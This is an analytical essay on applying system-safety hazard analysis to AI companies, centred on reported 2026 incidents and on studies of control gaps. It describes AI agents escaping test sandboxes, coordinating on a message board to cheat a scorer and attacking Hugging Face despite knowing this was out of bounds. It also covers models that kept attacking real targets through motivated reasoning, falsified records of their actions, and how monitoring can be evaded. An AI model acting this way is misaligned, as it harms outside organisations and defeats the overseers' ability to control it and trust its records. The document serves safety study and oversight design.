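| 27 June | Used the service as a message board during ExploitGym | A security alert led responders to the test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
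| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service, having already taken control of it | Responders found that it was compromised | Took it offline, fixed some flaws and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | Nothing reported | Had restarted the cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing reported | |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
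| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's systems | A security alert | Began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | | Evidence linked the agents to Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test |

Staff stopped the test 22 days after the June alert, when the agents had been back on the internet for more than 11 days. The alert on 19 July was about their activity inside OpenAI, so the first news of the attack on Hugging Face came from the victim. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it announced the break-in.

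The feedback did not reach the people who needed it. Responders had found the message board in June, yet OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it or how much the agents' communication mattered when they dealt with the compromised service in July. They repaired the service and restarted the tests, and the agents found another way out within about a day. AECL had made a similar mistake with the Therac-25 when it modified a microswitch and assumed this had removed the danger.

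OpenAI does not explain why its on-call staff let the test continue in June. The alert may have looked normal to them, because a test of hacking ability is bound to produce signs of hacking. It is also unclear who had the final say on whether to continue. OpenAI's plan of action includes clarifying who can decide to pause an activity when a model misbehaves.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

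A faster alert might not have been enough, since the people who received the June alert decided not to stop the test. A change to the decision rule may matter more. In June, responders needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched had used the message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, played a smaller part.

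Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up.

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already found a way to cheat that produced the right answers, but they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the cheat would have worked. In STAMP's terms, the agents attacked a real company because they had a false process model of the scorer.

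That mistake does not explain why the agents were willing to attack anyone. According to METR, they recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's efforts to cheat, and because they tended to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part.

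Fortune (2026) had earlier quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He may be right that it was not trying to cause damage, but METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, found that they knew they were out of bounds.

METR's investigation was limited to dates that OpenAI chose, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the incident, so most of the timeline above relies on OpenAI's own account. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse much of it. Their evidence was therefore not fully independent of the models they were investigating. Unlike METR, which needed OpenAI's invitation, the NTSB could investigate the Tempe crash without Uber's.

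### Anthropic and its contractor

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found six test runs, out of 141,006, in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest was in April.

A contractor called Irregular provided the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Neither company noticed until Anthropic began its review on 23 July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either.

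OpenAI received warnings and responded too weakly, whereas Anthropic received none for about three months. But both companies had removed their usual safeguards to run the tests and relied on isolation that was weaker than they thought.

Anthropic does not say what the misunderstanding was. When two controllers share responsibility, each may assume the other has dealt with something, as the Asiana pilot did when he thought his colleague had switched off both flight directors. A contractor that works for several AI companies could also spread one wrong setting to all of them. Their test results might then seem to confirm one another while sharing the same flaw. But a contractor that finds a mistake can fix it for every client at once, if it is allowed to tell them about one another's incidents.

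Anthropic has since asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify before each test that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task can be solved, and monitor the model in real time (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

They should also tell a model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The first is a safety constraint, which still applies if someone has left the connection open. The second describes the environment, and if it is false, it gives the model a false process model.

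A false claim about the internet cannot explain every incident, however. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

### Pauses as control actions

Both companies paused some of their work after these incidents. A pause is a control action, and it can be unsafe if it comes too late or ends too soon.

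| Activity paused | Trigger | What ended the pause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber tests, until 7 July | Agents had taken control of a shared service | Repairs to the service |
| Anthropic's cyber tests, from 23 July | Its review found signs of internet access | Stronger isolation, monitoring and rules for outside testers |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training, for several weeks | The incidents in its tests | New monitoring, though some training was still paused on 31 August |
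| OpenAI's frontier training, in August | The Hugging Face incident and concern about its next model, Astra | New safeguards, introduced in stages |
| OpenAI's frontier training, for 11 days from September | A research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access | Repairs, after agents had tested the defences |

OpenAI's first pause ended too soon, because staff had fixed particular flaws without establishing that the agents could no longer get out. The August pause had a broader purpose. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was moving resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the new safeguards to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

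The new safeguards did not prevent the September incident. This time, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences before resuming training on 1 October. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped from their restricted environments and reached the internet, and OpenAI then made repairs.

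That is a better reason to end a pause than the repairs in July, because someone had looked for other ways out. But OpenAI concluded only that its tests had revealed no way online that was both easy for agents to use and hidden from its monitoring. A difficult route, or one that the monitoring would detect, could still exist.

OpenAI also decided for itself when its defences were good enough. It published *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood published the results of a separate review from earlier in the year. They had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had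 not verified this.

### Organisational accident or dangerous models?

One reading is that these were organisational accidents. The companies removed safeguards, did not check the ones that remained, and in OpenAI's case did not act on warnings. The other reading is that the incidents show that the models were disposed to break rules and harm others to get a good score. Each reading explains some facts better than the other.

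| Fact | As an organisational accident | As a disposition of the models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test continued after the June alert | Staff underestimated the danger | Not explained |
| Claude reached real systems through an open connection | Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other | Not explained |
| Agents joined the attack on Hugging Face knowing it was out of bounds | Explains only why they were able to | They put the group's goal first |
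| Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that a target was real and carried on | Misleading instructions may have contributed | It kept pursuing its task |
| Mythos 5 misbehaved when it was allowed on the internet | Monitoring did not prevent it | It was willing to exceed its permission |

Anthropic's view changed over the summer. On 30 July it called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model. A month later, it still blamed weak operational security but added two model failures: recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task, and motivated reasoning, in which a model explains away inconvenient evidence.

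Mythos 5 showed motivated reasoning in Irregular's environment. It first reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026. The software it released ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model stopped when it identified its target as real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic warns that three incidents in different tests are not a controlled comparison of its models.

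OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack an "outlier scenario", caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But by 23 October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The Straits Times does not say how serious these cases were, but the number makes it harder to treat such behaviour as isolated.

The two readings overlap because companies shape their models' dispositions through training. OpenAI found that it had rewarded models for getting around restrictions when their intended tools failed, and that this behaviour increased during one training run. In STAMP's terms, rewarding a model for cheating is an unsafe control action. The company's feedback showed that the model had succeeded, but not how.

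Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its environment and attacked other systems. Neither the version from before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment is good evidence that training on flawed tasks can make a model behave this way, but it does not prove that such training caused the real incidents.

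The flawed tasks had organisational causes too. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, an example of the drift towards danger that Rasmussen described. In April it stopped changing the tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Even afterwards, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about a task as false alarms.

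The readings still suggest different priorities. If the main problem is organisational, companies should concentrate on isolation, monitoring and the authority to stop a test. If the main problem is the models' disposition, those measures will delay further break-ins, but agents will use the next opening they find. The quick escape after OpenAI's repairs in July supports the second view. However, OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software it gives customers. The result is preliminary and comes from the company's own test, but it suggests that the disposition depends heavily on the system around the model.

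The organisational failures closely resemble those in the earlier accidents, but the agents' behaviour has no counterpart there. Unlike the Therac-25's beam, OpenAI's agents looked for gaps in their safeguards, and about 7% of those METR studied also falsified parts of the record of their actions. The falsifications METR found were small tests meant to fool the automated scorer, not people, but staff would have relied on the same records to find out what the agents had done.

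## What does hazard analysis find in AI companies that model testing misses?

Before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, two studies had applied hazard analysis to companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Both examined agents that a company's own staff use to write code or run experiments. Such an agent can change the company's software, possibly including the tools that test and monitor the agent, so it could do serious damage before the public uses the model.

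AI companies rely heavily on testing the models themselves. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as finding security flaws, and alignment tests measure how it tends to behave. The two studies instead looked for dangers in the system around the model.

### A shutdown delayed by commercial pressure

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Simon Mylius, 2025) applies System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to a company whose researchers use an agent to run experiments on confidential code. The agent can edit files in a local code repository and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. Mylius took this scenario from a paper by Korbak and colleagues that sketches a safety case (a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use). His analysis starts once the agent is in use and leaves out earlier testing.

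Mylius names 18 hazards and six losses, including stolen intellectual property and legal violations. Only four of the hazards appear in the paper, all involving the agent sending secrets out of the company or creating a way to do so. He follows the most direct one, in which the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders.

One safeguard against this hazard is the security team's command to shut the agent down. The team might never give the command, give it for no good reason, give it too late, or keep the agent off for longer than necessary. To explain how it could come too late, Mylius describes a team that catches the agent trying to send data out but lets it carry on, because the company wants some urgent research finished. He gives four causes:

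- The company's research goals conflict with its security rules.
- The team wrongly believes that closer monitoring will be enough to keep the data in.
- Security staff lack the authority to enforce a shutdown when research leaders resist.
- The people deciding underestimate the damage from a leak compared with the cost of a delay.

The agent then succeeds in sending the data out, and staff learn that an important project can override the shutdown rule.

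No model test could reveal this weakness, because the agent would get the same score whether or not the security team had the authority to stop it. A drill, which tests the company rather than the model, might reveal it, particularly if the company held the drill just before a deadline without warning its research managers.

The scenario is familiar from the Tempe crash, where Uber's staff reportedly had no authority to halt testing either. STPA helps by tying the problem to a particular command, so that the company can write a requirement for it. For example, the requirement might let the security team shut down an agent without research leaders' consent.

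Mylius also analyzes a software bug that leaves the agent's memory intact after a reset, and two scenarios in which the agent evades its safeguards. An ordinary software test could find the bug, and capability evaluations can help show whether the agent is capable of evasion. He accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

### Reading safety policies as a design

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Carlucci, Fillingham, Walpole and Kryś applied three methods to a fictional but typical company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. The agent works under safeguards that real companies have publicly described, such as automated monitoring and human review of new code. They examined how people could still lose the ability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

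The first method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), comes from a 2015 MIT thesis. Engineers use it early in a project, when all they have is a document describing how people will run the system. The analyst reads the document as a design and checks that, in each control loop, someone is responsible for each command and gets feedback about its effects.

AI companies do not publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies' reports on their models, and current law. Where these sources did not name a controller or describe the feedback, the researchers recorded a gap instead of guessing.

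They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in a structure of 21 control relationships. The sources describe monitoring and code review in some detail, and the open questions there are mostly about quantity, such as whether human reviewers can keep up with the volume of new code. The sources are much vaguer about who makes and maintains the rules. Four actions have no named person or team to carry them out:

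- keeping the policy on what the agent may access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, and writing the quarterly summaries that California requires
- pausing or restricting a model, or switching to a weaker but trusted one, when confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The second and fourth are legal duties in California, so outsiders might expect to be able to check who performs them.

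The sources also do not identify who writes the rules enforced by four of the safeguards: access controls, lists of permitted commands, automatic security tests and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can reach). Code reviewers examine changes one at a time, so they may not notice when many small exceptions together make the rules much looser.

The third main finding is an imbalance of authority. A senior safety executive may let staff use a new model temporarily before its audit is complete, but Carlucci and colleagues found no counterpart with the authority to reduce a model's use. Their own table of controllers qualifies this, because it gives the same executive the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment when deciding how far to scale up. The executive can therefore plan a smaller deployment, but the public documents do not say who can withdraw a model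 that staff are already using.

These gaps are not in the model, so a capability evaluation or alignment test could not reveal them. An employee could check many of them by asking a colleague, and the researchers stress that a company may have the missing controllers but not have named them publicly. The problem seems to have been real in at least one company, since OpenAI planned after the Hugging Face break-in to clarify who could pause an activity when a model misbehaved.

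### A stop command that comes too late

For the STPA part of the study, Carlucci and colleagues modeled the company as three controllers: a software engineer, a safety and security team, and the agent, which controls the company's code. They examined seven commands and highlighted one unsafe control action, in which the safety team stops the agent only after it has produced dangerous or harmful output.

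They give two general explanations. The team may know that it should act but have to follow a slow decision procedure, or the warning may reach the team late. In another of their scenarios, the stop command works as designed but prevents very little, because automated systems have already picked up and spread the harmful code before the command arrives.

The companies' accounts suggest that timing is a concern. According to the sources Carlucci and colleagues collected, OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it monitored about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with review about 30 minutes later. Anthropic's staff reviewed about 30 summaries a week. Some agents work alone for hours or a whole day, and both companies describe reviewing a session after it has ended. A stop command prompted by such a review comes too late for that session, although automatic filters can block some dangerous actions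 while the agent is working.

Barrett and colleagues also expect badly timed commands to be particularly hard to prevent when an AI system acts faster than the people controlling it.

Model testing can measure how quickly an agent could do damage, but not how long the company's staff take to notice, decide and act. The company needs both figures to know whether a stop command would arrive in time. The study derives from this comparison a safety constraint that people must be able to detect and stop any safety-relevant action faster than the agent can carry it out. If they cannot, the company must slow the agent down or hold back its output until they catch up.

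### How ordinary work can weaken the controls

The third method is the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), developed by Erik Hollnagel, whose definition of safety Leveson considers too vague. Analysts use FRAM to examine whether a system can become dangerous even when every control works as designed. The analyst divides the work into activities, called functions, and records what each one needs and produces. Because the way people work varies, the analyst then considers what happens when several functions are at the poor end of their normal range at once. "Resonance" refers to the combined effect, which can be much larger than any of the individual variations.

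Carlucci and colleagues modelled six functions: the developer's work with the agent, the agent's coding, the review and integration of its code, monitoring, the computing infrastructure, and the company's policies. The last two affect the other four.

An example based on their descriptions shows how variations that are each normal in a working day could combine. A developer in a hurry gives the agent a vague instruction. The agent removes a security check that it wrongly considers redundant, and writes a convincing explanation. The monitoring system's risk score arrives too late for the code review, so the reviewer relies on the explanation and the developer's approval, and accepts the change.

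The study identifies four ways in which such variation could weaken the controls over time.

| Pattern | What happens | What a model test could show |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated drift | Staff grant more exceptions, drop monitoring rules that never catch anything, and leave review rules unchanged while agents write more code | Nothing about the drift |
| Model swap | The company upgrades the agent overnight, but its monitoring still suits the old model | How the new model differs from the old one |
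| Codebase saturation | Code written by the agent becomes the standard for judging its later code | Whether the agent makes systematic errors, if testers have an independent standard |
| Explanation-led review | Reviewers check whether the code does what the agent's explanation claims, instead of judging it for themselves | Whether the agent's explanations are accurate, but not how they influence reviewers |

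Correlated drift is the best reason to look beyond the model. It is the drift Rasmussen described, affecting several safeguards at once. Staff face the same pressure to work quickly and the same tiresome false alarms whichever safeguard they look after, so the safeguards tend to weaken together. A company with four layers of protection could then have much less protection than it thinks. Testers could examine the same model every month and get the same results while the safeguards weakened.

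The model swap is a weaker example of a hazard that model testing misses, because more testing is part of the remedy. The danger arises when staff start using a new model before the company has finished testing it or adjusted its monitoring.

FRAM needed one substantial change for this study. It normally assumes that machines behave consistently, but an AI agent's work varies as much as a person's and happens at machine speed. FRAM also assumes that everyone and everything in the system is doing its best. Carlucci and colleagues could not remove this assumption, which would be false if an agent were deliberately working against its controls. They also discarded some of the patterns they first considered, including one that was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed and another that was ordinary software maintenance.

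### What only model tests can show

Both hazard analyses depend on important assumptions about the models. Mylius's control structure includes a weaker AI model that monitors the agent, and he assumes that this monitor is incapable of scheming. If he is wrong, the monitor could be helping the agent evade control, and an analyst could not discover this from a diagram of the control structure.

Carlucci and colleagues' study similarly depends on model testing. Someone has to measure the agent's abilities to tell whether its safeguards are strong enough, or whether staff have given it a task beyond what the company has validated it for. The study also cannot estimate how often an agent would misbehave, which a company needs to know to decide how much monitoring is enough.

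Mylius therefore expects testing and hazard analysis to inform each other. The people in charge would use test results to correct their process models, and testers would use the hazard analysis to identify which abilities matter. For example, if staff take 30 minutes to stop an agent, testers could measure how much damage it can do in that time, which is more useful than asking whether the model is dangerous in general.

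Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows what can go wrong when an argument depends mainly on model tests. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model used inside the company could cause severe harm only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled people and had a basic understanding of its own situation. DeepMind then presented test results as evidence that the model fell short.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues, reports how six outside reviewers assessed DeepMind's argument that its model lacked the abilities needed for scheming. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but weak support for the more important claim that it lacked these abilities in real use.

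The reviewers also looked for ways to cause severe harm without either ability. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Neither failure required stealth, because the faulty software went through a channel that was already trusted.

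CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both events were accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument appears to concern only models that pursue their own goals. The accidents still weaken the argument, because a misaligned model might need to get only one bad change past ordinary checks.

The reviewers concluded that tests of a product alone cannot justify using it where it could cause severe harm. The company also needs evidence about its processes and organisation, as aviation and nuclear companies do. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make a real decision or published it only as research. Two of the reviewers, Fillingham and Walpole, also worked on the coding agent study, so the two papers are not independent support for the same conclusion.

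Model tests can also miss faults in the model itself. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some faults in agents, such as relying on outdated information, may appear only in real use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, calls for tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested.

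The line between testing a model and testing a system is also less clear than the two hazard studies suggest. Companies already run exercises in which they tell an agent to sabotage code and check whether their monitoring catches it. If these exercises also included the staff who receive the alerts and the managers who can order a shutdown, they could test much of what STPA finds by analysis.

Comparing hazard analysis only with model testing is also a little unfair, since nobody expects a capability evaluation to discover that a company has put no one in charge of pausing its models. An ordinary management audit might discover this, but neither study compares hazard analysis with one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* does suggest that someone needs to look for such gaps. Its contributors judge that existing methods could probably have prevented some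 recent AI incidents, and they want research into why organisations fail to apply them.

### What the two studies could not establish

Neither study examined a real company from the inside. Mylius analysed a hypothetical set-up, and Carlucci and colleagues used only public documents. They had feared the documents would contain too little information, but found enough to build a plausible control structure. But FRAM is meant for studying how people actually work, which usually requires watching them. The researchers could study only companies' descriptions of the work, so they do not claim that any of the four drift patterns is happening.

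They also don't rank their findings, because they would need records of incidents, alerts and reviews to estimate how likely or severe each problem is. They argue that numbers based on public documents would seem more precise than they are. This is reasonable, but it leaves a manager with about 50 gaps and no advice on which to close first.

The results also depend on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other people using the same sources would draw different control structures and find different hazards. In their tables, for example, they link the late stop command to the hazard that safeguards do not match the agent's abilities, but not to the hazard that the agent works faster than people can detect and intervene, which seems a closer fit.

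They also used one language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios, which they say were independently verified, and another to sort these into 35 general types. They warn that using the models could have skewed which scenarios they considered, and they describe the results as candidates, not a complete list. Mylius sees such help as an advantage because it saves experts' time. But a company that used its own model to analyse that model's dangers would let the system under evaluation influence the evaluation, which is one of the hazards in the coding agent study.

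### What should companies disclose?

Outsiders could check many of these findings if companies published more. Carlucci and colleagues distinguish between information about a company's structure and information about its operations. A detailed description of who is responsible for what could fill most of the gaps found with STECA, and a company could write it once and update it occasionally. Drift is different, because a description of the controls can stay accurate while the controls get weaker. To detect drift, an auditor would need regular measurements, such as:

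- the share of agent activity that the company monitors
- the time between an alert and an intervention
- the amount of code that agents submit compared with what reviewers can handle
- the quality of a sample of reviews
- the number and age of exceptions to the rules

An attacker could use some of these figures to learn which activity goes unmonitored or how long staff take to react. The researchers therefore propose two tiers of disclosure. The public would get combined or redacted figures in safety reports, and a designated auditor, such as a government AI safety institute, would get the full data in confidence. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case similarly recommend that companies state when they are withholding evidence, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted outsiders where possible.

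California already has something like two tiers of disclosure. Its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers can submit these summaries confidentially, and the Act exempts the summaries from the state's public records law. The law firm ZwillGen notes that developers may also redact what they publish for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or security.

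Under SB 53, the public can read how a company's controls are supposed to work, and the state receives a summary of the company's own conclusions. The two-tier proposal would differ mainly by adding measurements of how the controls perform over time and letting someone outside the company examine the data behind those measurements.

SB 53 could do more about the structural gaps without being amended. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, companies must specify their internal governance structures in their published frameworks and review the frameworks every year. A regulator could reasonably expect such a framework to state who can pause a model. But a company could comply by naming one executive for all four unassigned actions without giving that person more time or authority, so a name alone would not prove that anything had improved.

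The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) helps developers of the most advanced models meet their duties under the AI Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can follow the Code or show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Carlucci and colleagues make much the same point about the European rules as about SB 53, which is that the rules give outsiders a description of a company's safety framework, but current AI regulation does not generally require regular operational figures.

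Published figures can also mislead. A company under pressure to report fast responses could close its alerts quickly without investigating them properly. An auditor with access to the full data would be more likely to notice this, if the company did not control what the auditor saw. OpenAI exercised that kind of control when it limited METR's investigation to certain dates. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that secure ways to give auditors deeper access are already possible, but that companies have not put all of them in place.

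## How good is the evidence that hazard analysis works?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) might find more hazards than other methods, give similar results whoever uses it, or lead to fewer accidents. These are separate claims, and the evidence for them differs. Researchers have counted hazards and measured agreement between users in a few small studies. The evidence about accidents comes largely from organisations describing their own successes.

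### Does STPA find more hazards?

The *STPA Primer* states that STPA finds a "superset" of the causes found by other techniques. This makes sense in theory, because STPA looks for unsafe interactions as well as component failures, but analysts can still miss causes in practice because they run out of time and ideas.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with fault tree analysis and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They knew of no earlier controlled experiment comparing the three. At the University of Stuttgart, 21 students in three groups wrote safety requirements for the software in a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning system. Each group used all three methods, one per system, and had two hours for each analysis.

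| Method | Share of all requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

Students using STPA found the most requirements but took the longest. They found 36% more in total than students using FMEA, but only about 10% more per minute. They had almost reached the two-hour limit, so they might have found more with extra time.

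The shares in the first column add up to 100%, which suggests that a requirement found with two methods was counted twice. If so, these shares show how many requirements each method produced, but not how many were found with that method alone. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner define the total in the second column as all the types found with the three methods, so the STPA results were not a superset of the others, because the students using STPA missed some types that were found with another method.

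The experiment may also have favoured STPA, because the list of types came partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws. Neither measure shows whether a requirement was correct or important. Each group handed in one joint report per system, so the comparison rests on three reports for each method, all by beginners.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe an earlier case study in which Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes. They found hazards that the standard aviation process had omitted, particularly those involving software, human behaviour and operations. This is useful evidence about the kinds of hazard STPA can help identify, but Leveson, who invented the method, was one of the people making the comparison.

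### Do analysts get the same results?

A longer list of hazards is better only if the extra entries are real hazards. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (2022) tested whether analysts got the same results when they repeated an analysis, and how closely their results matched a reference standard. STPA identified more risks than the two other systems-based methods in the study, but all three had only weak to moderate reliability and validity.

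Hulme and Stanton's *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* reports a larger test of accident investigation methods, in which 30 expert analysts did 180 hours of work. Agreement was again weak to moderate, but analysts using Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) agreed with one another significantly more than those using AcciMap or a newer method, AcciNet. Stanton and colleagues had earlier recommended AcciMap for road crashes on the basis of expert judgment, so experts may not prefer the method that gives the most consistent results.

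CAST's better score may not carry over to STPA. Investigators using CAST all start from the same accident, while analysts using STPA have to imagine accidents that have not happened, which leaves more room to disagree.

Disagreement between two teams of analysts can at least indicate how much they have missed, which a company with only one team can't estimate this way. Suppose each team finds 40 loss scenarios in the same system, and 20 appear on both lists. Each team has found half of the other's scenarios, so a rough estimate of the total is 40 × 40 ÷ 20 = 80. Together the teams have found 60, so they have missed about 20. The number missed is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious scenarios and miss the obscure ones.

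### What Google reports

Google has published detailed accounts of using STPA on software. Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025) say in *STPA for Software Systems* that the company first used it in 2020. Their main example is a planned system for putting road closures on Google Maps. The software would receive regular lists of closures, compare each list with the previous one and send Maps only the changes.

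Suppose 25th Street first appears on the second list, but the update to Maps fails. The third list also includes 25th Street, so the software detects no change and never resends the update. Maps would keep routing drivers down a closed street even though every component had worked as designed. In STPA's terms, the software used the previous list as its process model of Maps and got no feedback from Maps itself.

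Klein says in Google's podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* that everyone who looked at the design had approved it. He and the developers then found about three gaps in an hour and a half of STPA. According to the slides, the analysis took 26 engineer-hours, compared with months if the problems had been found after launch, and the incident "never happened" because of STPA.

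This is good evidence that STPA can find a serious design flaw that reviewers have missed, but weaker evidence that it prevented an incident, because testers might have caught the flaw before launch. *The demon of the gaps*, an essay on software reliability, questions asking how many past incidents a measure would have prevented. It proposes viewing such measures as improving the odds that a system keeps running.

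In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, an article for the computing association USENIX, Falzone and Sloss (2024) report that STPA found hundreds of scenarios and that each analysis took weeks of engineers' time. Their main example is a real outage. A program at Google automatically cut the computing quota of any service that consistently used less than its allowance. In 2021 it received a figure that was far too low for a critical service, and scheduled a cut. The cut was delayed for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but nobody was warned about it.

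STPA describes the problem well, since the delay was a safeguard that depended on feedback nobody had provided. But explaining an outage afterwards is easier than predicting it. According to the article, failures at Google had become rarer over 25 years, mostly before the company used STPA, so a continued decline would not show that STPA caused it.

None of these accounts compares outage rates with and without STPA. Google could make that comparison by randomly choosing which of many similar services to analyse, then counting later outages in both groups. AI developers could not use this method to test whether STPA prevents catastrophes, because there are too few companies and too few catastrophes. They would have to measure something more common, such as near misses, or plant flaws in a design and see how many the analysts find.

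Google also reports that the method has been hard to spread. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus recalls that engineers who heard about the Mars Polar Lander could not see how it applied to their own software. Only about half of those who registered for the first three-day workshop came, and most attendees never tried STPA on their own systems.

*STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes a trial, apparently also at Google, which suggests that a small analysis takes a manageable amount of time. Two facilitators and a programme owner spent about 50 hours on it over four months. They called the result accurate but "not exhaustive". The programme supplied staff with training material on generative AI, so the trial provides little evidence about analysing an AI model.

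### What practitioners expect

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* reports what 30 AI industry practitioners at six companies thought of STPA and FMEA. The participants, interviewed between June and August 2022, were 11 researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers. They worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning but had no expertise in safety engineering. They heard a five-minute introduction to each method and then discussed it for about ten minutes.

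Most welcomed the structure, and many liked the way STPA starts from stakeholders and losses. They also named several obstacles:

- Companies reward product teams for launches and research teams for papers, so safety work can look like a delay.
- It is often unclear who should assess a dataset or model, and the people who assess it may lack the power to act on what they find.
- Teams are short of time, suitable data and people who understand the communities at risk.
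- It is hard to draw a control structure for a model, or to analyse a product that has no defined use.

One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Participants expected STPA to need more training than FMEA, because many already knew processes like FMEA. They were interested in trying STPA only if they could see concrete evidence of what it delivered.

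These are first impressions, mostly from people whose job is to reduce harm. The sample included only two engineers, so the study provides little evidence about how willing model builders would be to do the analysis. The paper also cites an earlier study in which Martelaro and colleagues interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning systems.

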